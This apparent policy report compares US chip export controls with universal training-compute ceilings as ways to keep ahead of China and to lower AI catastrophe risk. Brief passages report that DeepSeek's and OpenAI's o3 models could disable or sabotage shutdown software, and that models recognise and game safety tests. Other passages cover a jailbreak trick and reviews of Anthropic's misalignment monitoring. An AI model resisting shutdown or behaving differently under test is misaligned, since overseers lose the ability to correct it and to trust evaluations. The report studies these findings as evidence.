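If a developer's care determines how dangerous its models are, the effect should be visible at Amodei's company, Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as low. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder forms. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the previous rating was "very low".

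METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

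If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, an equally capable model from a less careful company might be about as safe, at least from loss of control. Anthropic's care would matter more as its models became more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

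Jurkovic and colleagues describe their misalignment review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They looked at only one developer, so they cannot show whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Their doubts are mostly about how much Anthropic can prove with its present methods.

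According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters. Because of the gap, it lowered its assessment of how well it had protected against chemical and biological misuse. Outsiders know about this lapse because Anthropic published it, so a simple count of known failures would make companies that disclose their failures look worse than secretive ones.

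### Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading closed models, whose weights are not public. One test was a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

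| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the two best |
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so they did not learn whether the public versions of those models would have refused. The result therefore doesn't prove that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. The simulated network also had no defenders, so success there does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

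The evaluation supports the narrower conclusion that a Chinese developer, Moonshot, offered a model that would help with hacking and could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights, which lets other people run the model on their own machines. A weaker model that anyone can download may pose a greater risk of misuse than a stronger one behind working safeguards.

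An earlier CAISI study, from September 2025, did compare safeguards. It reported that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests that a developer's nationality helped predict how easily its models could be misused at the time. But CAISI tested only one Chinese company, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

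### Comparing safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan. But Lianhe Zaobao's *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳 榜首Anthropic评级仅C+* (2026) reports that its overall grade was only a C+.

The grades in the institute's December 2025 edition only partly followed nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. But the American companies xAI and Meta received a D, the same grade as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Alibaba received a D−. The American companies did better on average, but nationality would have been a bad way to judge xAI or Meta. The experts rely heavily on what companies publish and tell the institute, so the grades measure disclosure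 and stated policy better than behaviour.

Chinese developers publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested other models privately. The total also averages about 95 releases per company, so it probably includes many minor versions. Without the same count for American companies, the figure can't show how much the two countries differ.

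Practices can also change quickly. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for managing the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As Liu Xiaojie (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will test every model it plans to publish without the filters of its online service, and then compare it with other developers' models:

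- A model weaker than the best open-weight model can go out once it passes the applicable safety tests.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further risk analysis and the approval of an ethics committee.
- A model that reaches the overall frontier also needs evidence of a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek's comparison makes sense for judging how much danger a new release adds, since anyone who wants a stronger model can already download one. But a dangerous model could pass because another company had published a more dangerous one. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own departments, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. That is less scrutiny than METR gave Anthropic and OpenAI, although those companies kept some control over what METR could publish. Liu adds that companies' voluntary promises may not hold when safety conflicts with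 profit.

DeepSeek's models still have some of the faults that worry safety researchers outside China. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 also sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown. The fault therefore occurs in models from both countries, but the two groups used different tests, so their results don't show where it is more common.

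Such tests are also becoming harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do, within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic's own risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

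## Which kind of control holds back a rival state?

Strategic denial requires only that the rival's models stay weaker or scarcer, whether or not they are dangerous. After four years of US chip controls, China has far less compute than the United States, but its best models are only months behind. A universal ceiling on training would restrain American companies first and let Chinese companies catch up to the limit.

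### The gap in compute and the gap in models

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate draws on customs records and includes chips made in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Neither figure for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

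Other estimates of the American advantage range from five to one, in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, to ten to one, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected a smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. The American chips are faster, though, so the gap in computing power would be larger than the gap in chip numbers.

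A ratio of compute can be turned into a length of time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the American stock grows at that rate, the time it takes to grow sevenfold is:

ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years

China, then, is about two years behind in hardware but much closer in models. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the technology analyst Dan Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

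Part of the difference exists because no American developer has the whole country's compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) treats the relevant comparison as the one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart, which has the American laboratory ahead by a factor of about 3.5 in compute. By the same formula, that is a lag of about 16 months. The models are closer than that, so something other than hardware has to explain the smaller gap.

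Some widely reported figures make the gap look smaller still. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. But most tests have a maximum score, so once the leader is close to it, the gap in scores can only shrink, even if the follower still takes just as long to reach each level. Harder tests, such as the browser attacks on which Kimi K3 failed completely, show larger differences.

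### Chinese-made chips

If China could make enough good AI chips, American controls would no longer deny it compute. Huawei is China's leading designer of these chips, and Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
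| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together. One of its systems joins 384, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72.

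The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Half use a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in quantity. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei that year would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

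US and allied controls on chipmaking machines are part of the reason Huawei trails Nvidia. Without the newest lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects this to last until at least 2030. CFR's earlier *China's AI Chip Deficit* also forecast that Huawei would fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even with very generous assumptions about its factories.

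Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) are more worried. According to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), the controls slowed China's chipmaking, but older machines are now helping it narrow the gap. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) forecasts that those machines will print millions of high-end processor dies this year. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each Ascend 950 contains two, so 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies. AEI's forecast is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's, and China may soon have plenty of processors but too little memory for them.

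American policy can change these proportions faster than Huawei can. The million H200s that the January 2026 rule could allow into China would supply more computing power than everything Huawei makes this year.

### How much of the shortage comes from the controls

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model said the model had less knowledge of the world than its closed rivals because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. David Feith, a former US official, told Congress in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent had made similar statements. A company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product, but it also has reasons to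 hide one from customers and investors, so these admissions are some evidence that the shortage is real.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of AI compute to limited capital as well as export controls. It reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without controls, companies with so much less revenue would probably buy fewer chips.

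The effects of chip controls and low spending are hard to separate, because low spending is partly a result of the controls. A company that can't get chips can't serve as many paying customers, and it has no reason to budget for chips it isn't allowed to buy.

The rest of the world offers a rough comparison for China. If the United States has 72% of AI compute and China 10%, all other countries together have about 18%, although most of them could buy chips freely. Permission to buy chips therefore does not guarantee a country a large share. But China has bigger internet companies and more AI developers than Europe or Japan, so without controls it would probably have bought much more than they did.

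Beijing's own policy is a third cause. After Washington approved some sales of H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying them, to create demand for Chinese chips, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). A shortage that continues because China discourages purchases is not a direct effect of American controls, though Beijing might care less about self-sufficiency if Washington had never cut off supplies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that government policy and industry constraints push Chinese developers towards goals other than building the most capable model.

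Prices could provide better evidence. If Chinese buyers pay much more than Americans for a restricted chip, they can afford it but aren't allowed to buy it. Smuggling already suggests this, since buyers would not pay extra for several hundred thousand smuggled chips if they could not afford legal ones. A careful record of prices over time would show when the controls made chips scarcer.

The new rule on rented chips, which existing data centres must meet by February 2027, provides another test. Some Chinese developers depend heavily on foreign data centres, while others train mostly at home. If the first group's models improved more slowly than the second group's after the deadline, the rule would be a likely reason. The comparison would work only if the data centres complied and researchers could find out which developers rent which chips.

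Rule changes also take time to affect models. The H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold in China while the rules allowed it will keep working for years. The Chinese models of 2026 therefore reflect several past versions of the controls, including some loose ones.

### Preserving a lead or creating a competitor

Supporters of the controls measure success in compute. Feith calls compute China's main chokepoint in AI and says the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies could lock in a commanding lead by 2028 if they tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and that otherwise China could compete near the frontier. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the independent figures on Huawei's output support its claim that the hardware gap is large.

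Graylin and Rosenwasser measure success by China's models and reach the opposite conclusion. After three years of tightening restrictions, they write, the gap had narrowed, and Chinese models were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the restrictions may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheap, self-sufficient set of technologies and give it away.

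The OpenRouter figures show that many developers like cheap models they can run themselves. They are less useful for judging capability, since a customer may choose a weaker model to save money. A narrowing gap also does not prove that the controls narrowed it. Chinese companies had less money, so they had strong reasons to economise on compute anyway, and with more chips they might have caught up faster.

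Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls restrict Chinese companies' compute, but predicts that hardware controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because better algorithms are replacing raw computing power as a source of progress. DeepSeek, for example, saved compute through better use of memory and synthetic training data. Chatham House would add limits on training compute and on access to finished models, so that a rival would have to get round several controls at once.

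Algorithmic gains help a rival catch up only if the leader does not have them too. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American company that adopts them can apply them to several times as much compute. Efficiency lets a company with few chips build a good model, but it does not cancel the advantage of having more chips unless the company keeps its methods secret or larger training runs stop yielding worthwhile improvements.

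Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) makes a case for loosening the controls that depends on superintelligence not being imminent. It argues that AI progress had plateaued, that models were becoming interchangeable, and that strict controls would give the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. Z.ai had already produced GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips, with coding abilities similar to those of American models. The commentary contrasts this position with that of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman, who would tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them if superintelligence is within reach.

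METR's findings about automated research at Anthropic suggest that progress has continued since February. The commentary's own reasoning now supports strict controls more than loose ones, although its point about lost sales is still valid.

Comparisons of chips or models leave out some of the economic costs of denial. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, so it can deny supplies too. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of semiconductor supplies as the United States.

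These disagreements are partly about when the controls are supposed to work. CSIS argued that China could combine smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips into clusters that match the biggest American ones for a while, but that it could no longer do so once a single model needs millions of chips. If so, a small gap in 2026 is weak evidence about the gap in 2030. But supporters of the controls can use this argument to explain away any disappointing result, so they should say in advance what gap they expect and by what date.

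### Distillation as a substitute for chips

A Chinese developer can get some of the benefit of American chips without owning or renting any. When it distils an American model, the American company has already done the expensive training, and also does the computing to produce each answer the developer trains on. Rules on chips do little about this, because the developer is buying text.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, since developers everywhere distil models and the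 practice is not in itself illegal, but developers usually distil their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones.

It is uncertain how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credit Chinese companies' efficiency. The US official has an interest in blaming distillation, and people close to the Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down.

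Distillation can't easily replace chips for every purpose. A developer still needs chips to run the finished model for its users, and it can copy only the abilities that customers can see in the stronger model. A company that only distilled would depend on another developer's progress and stay behind the model it copied, although it could overtake the original in some areas by adding its own training.

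American companies can try to detect and block customers who collect their models' answers to train other models, a practice called distillation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) names a crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures that could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. If Chinese progress slowed soon after the companies blocked access, while the chip supply stayed the same, that would be good evidence that distillation had mattered.

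A government could go further and deny foreigners the models themselves. The United States did this with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, citing a possible way to bypass their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5. An actor-based control on an online service can shut out every customer at once, whereas one on chips delays a single shipment while officials check the buyer.

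### What a ceiling would do to the follower

A universal cap on training compute, by contrast, lets the follower catch up. Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 3.5 times as much compute as the follower's, and both grow 2.5-fold a year. Without a cap, the leader keeps its 3.5-to-1 advantage for as long as those growth rates last. If a treaty caps training runs at the leader's current level, the leader stops growing, while the follower keeps growing for about 16 months until it reaches the cap and both train with the same amount of compute.

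A ceiling on training compute does not restrict a trailing state's runs below the limit. The highest ceiling among the main proposals is 10^27 FLOP, and the chips China had at the end of 2025 could in principle carry out six 90-day runs of that size at once, though they were spread among many companies and places. A ceiling low enough to stop China would also stop every American company.

The follower might catch up more slowly than this example suggests. The LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the second group is large, a slower leader also slows the follower, because there are fewer new American models to copy. A government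 can't tell from the present lag in months which group is larger, so the lag is a poor guide to what would happen under a ceiling.

A limit on training would also leave other advantages in place. Parrack considers a policy in which the United States limits the compute it spends on AI research while continuing to run AI for its economy and armed forces. On Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times China's compute, suppose China spends half of its share on research and the United States spends the same amount:

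(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

The United States would then have 17 times as much compute left for running models. It could put several AI systems on defence for every one that China used to attack. A ceiling therefore sets the leader back much less than a comparison of training runs suggests.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, many equally good models may not help against one exceptional model that finds a flaw nobody else can see, though a ceiling would also make such a model less likely. Second, the nine-to-one advantage depends on China's continued shortage of chips. If China made an end to chip controls a condition of accepting the ceiling, it could buy more chips and narrow the gap in deployment too.

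### When a state seeking advantage might accept one

A leading state gives up little by accepting a ceiling if it can't keep its lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can distil American models or steal their weights, and notes that the leading laboratories are not on course to withstand theft by a state. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security. By this argument, a government has more to lose from a ceiling if it is better at keeping its companies' models secret.

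Speed may also be worth less than it appears. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A developer that has to stop after an accident gains nothing from having hurried. A government could conclude that a limit both sides observe would delay it less than the failures the limit would prevent. A state also gains no advantage from a model it can't control, however advanced the model is.

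A leading country might prefer a ceiling if it expected to be overtaken, since equality is better than second place. China might likewise accept one if it expected the gap in chips to keep growing, as the forecasts for Huawei imply it will. But the two countries' interests overlap only if neither is too confident. A leader sure it will win has no reason to stop, and if China is sure it will soon draw level, it has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

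Some American writers want to use the US lead in AI to get a better agreement with China. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the historian Hal Brands argues that the United States can slow down but must secure Chinese restraint in return. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests extending the lead to gain time and leverage in negotiations. Denying China compute could make it more willing to accept a ceiling, since the alternative would be to fall further behind. It could also convince China that the United States would use any agreement to keep it weak.

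A treaty could cap each country's total compute at a different level, which would preserve a lead in a way that a single limit on training runs does not. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits of this kind, capping the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. The United States could have built more ships than anyone, but it accepted a limit that saved money and kept Japan's fleet smaller. Japan came to resent its lower limit, however, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

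## Which kind of control lowers the risk of catastrophe more?

Keeping chips from one developer reduces the danger from that developer but doesn't restrict the others. A ceiling on training applies to every developer, but it reduces the danger only if it is low enough to prevent training that at least one of them would otherwise do. Which control lowers the risk more depends on how much of the danger comes from the developers denied chips and how much from the rest, and on how well each rule works in practice.

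### The safety case for denial

Each additional developer at the frontier increases the risk that a model will escape control or that someone will steal its weights. Chip controls that keep a country's companies away from the frontier reduce this risk. They also need no treaty, and the United States has enforced them since 2022.

A second benefit of chip controls, according to the lead-time argument, is that they hold back the followers and so give the leading developer time to be careful. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model or repair its security and still come out first, but one only weeks ahead probably can't.

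In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggests that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they gained a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment research. He thinks a delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive or hack in ways worth studying. He proposes that developers in democracies slow down together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety without relaxing its export controls.

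Denying China compute through export controls may be what allows the United States to slow its AI development. Parrack's argument that the United States can slow down depends on it having about nine times as much compute as China. Among other objections, Parrack considers that the export controls might fail after the United States has already slowed.

A government that controls the chip supply can also offer access in return for safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would limit sales to countries without effective regulation of frontier AI. China could get looser restrictions by giving verifiable assurances. The offer appeals to China only while it is short of chips, so smuggling and better Chinese chips both weaken it.

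### Does the leader spend its lead on safety?

Chip controls don't require the leader to slow down. An American company with a year's lead can use it to test its models or to train bigger ones, and US export law permits either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries accept permanent risks when they give up safety oversight for a temporary technological lead. The paper is about deregulation, but its criticism also applies to a policy that widens the lead and places no requirements on the companies that have it.

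Amodei wrote, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. American developers can therefore use most of their lead over China to slow down only if they do so together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed that July, describes each company and each country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

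The lead may also be too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would turn to denial only if that failed, with the United States holding China back to gain time and developing AI as slowly as it could without losing.

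Denial could also make the country it targets less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it raised a player's chance of a setback. Players who fell behind tended to choose it more often, and those who were ahead less often. This is weak evidence about how governments would act. The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses, and the result on race position came from exploratory analysis.

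### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from teams that make models more capable.

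Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a leading developer will give up some time for safety. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead Amodei described over Chinese models. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, so we can infer little from the decision about whether chip controls made the delay possible.

Delaying the training run from November to January will barely postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the run with better methods than it had in November.

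Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. Developers would lose fairly little during each wait, because they could keep working with a model only slightly weaker than the newest one.

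| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |

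All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure delay rather than safety, and Anthropic may gain more safety than a delay of two or three days suggests. Better security would protect later models too, and 100 people working for six weeks is about 12 years of one person's work. It is too early to say what that work will achieve.

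Earlier promises are a reason for caution. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

A leading developer could do a lot for safety without extra lead time by giving up some revenue. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. The percentages depend on assumed inputs, but the result weakens the claim that developers need a long lead to be careful.

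### The case for limiting everyone

A universal limit does not depend on the leader's goodwill or on knowing in advance which developer will be careless. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would set the same ceiling for American and Chinese companies. If the danger comes mainly from how capable a model is, the leader will reach dangerous capabilities first, so a rule that exempts the leader misses the earliest threat.

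*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an economic reason for a rule that applies to every company. It models three identical companies during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The company that finishes first has the best chance of a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any company ruins all three, but each considers only its own losses when it decides how fast to go.

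| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three nearly stops research on capabilities | Varies by company | 57% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one company achieves only 27% of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three. The model's nearest equivalent to denial is cutting the field from three companies to two, which does almost as much as a common rule with a one-year limit on delay. But Gan assumes that the total danger at any given speed is the same however many companies there are, so the 53% figure for that cut reflects weaker competition, not the removal of a dangerous developer. The model also leaves out foreign rivals.

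The 75% risk from racing is an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If racing carries a 25% risk, the unrestricted common rule leaves a risk of about 4%. That rule is close to a ban, since companies would spend only 0.06% of their compute on making models more capable. The result also depends on safety research continuing during the delay. If researchers learned nothing about safety, going slower would raise the risk in this model, because people would be exposed to dangerous AI for longer.

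The main objection to universal rules is that the ones governments have passed, such as the EU's threshold, do not limit training. The White House accord of September 2026 does not restrict speed either. Gan calculates that if such agreements led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset part of the benefit by racing harder.

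A rule requiring proof of safety might also fail to stop anyone. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make contested judgements under pressure to let work continue, and companies might continue dangerous projects with official approval.

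Limits on compute don't require those judgements, but they have to be tight. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026), proposes capping the share of compute that each company spends on capabilities research. In its example of a company's accounts, that share is 64%. A cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid, AI-driven progress by about a year, which Larsen and Dean think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. By comparison, joint American and Chinese action in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

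### A model with two developers

A simple calculation shows how the two designs compare. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real developer's risk. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a follower has a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

If denial stops the follower completely, only the leader's 5% risk of causing a catastrophe remains. A ceiling that halves both risks leaves a total of 1 − (0.975 × 0.95), or 7.4%, so full denial is better. But if denial cuts the follower's risk by only 60%, from 10% to 4%, the total is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96), or 8.8%, and the ceiling is better.

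The two rules lower total risk equally when denial removes 75% of the follower's risk. For small risks, the total is close to the sum of the parts, so the ceiling removes about half of 15 percentage points, or 7.5. To match that, denial must remove about 7.5 of the follower's 10 percentage points.

The table varies the inputs. The ceiling halves every risk unless the row gives another figure.

| Assumptions | No control | Full denial | 60% denial | Ceiling |
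|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 5%, follower 10% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Leader 10%, follower 5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Three leaders at 5% each, follower 10% | 22.8% | 14.3% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Leader 5%, follower 10%, ceiling cuts risks by a fifth | 14.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Leader 5%, follower 10%, shared cause | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Both 7.5%, shared cause | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

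Denial works best when the follower is much more dangerous than the leader. If the leader is more dangerous, even perfect denial leaves more risk than the ceiling. Perfect denial also leaves more risk than the ceiling when there are three leaders, which is closer to the real situation because several American companies are at the frontier and chip controls restrain none of them. But a weak ceiling leaves more risk than fairly leaky denial.

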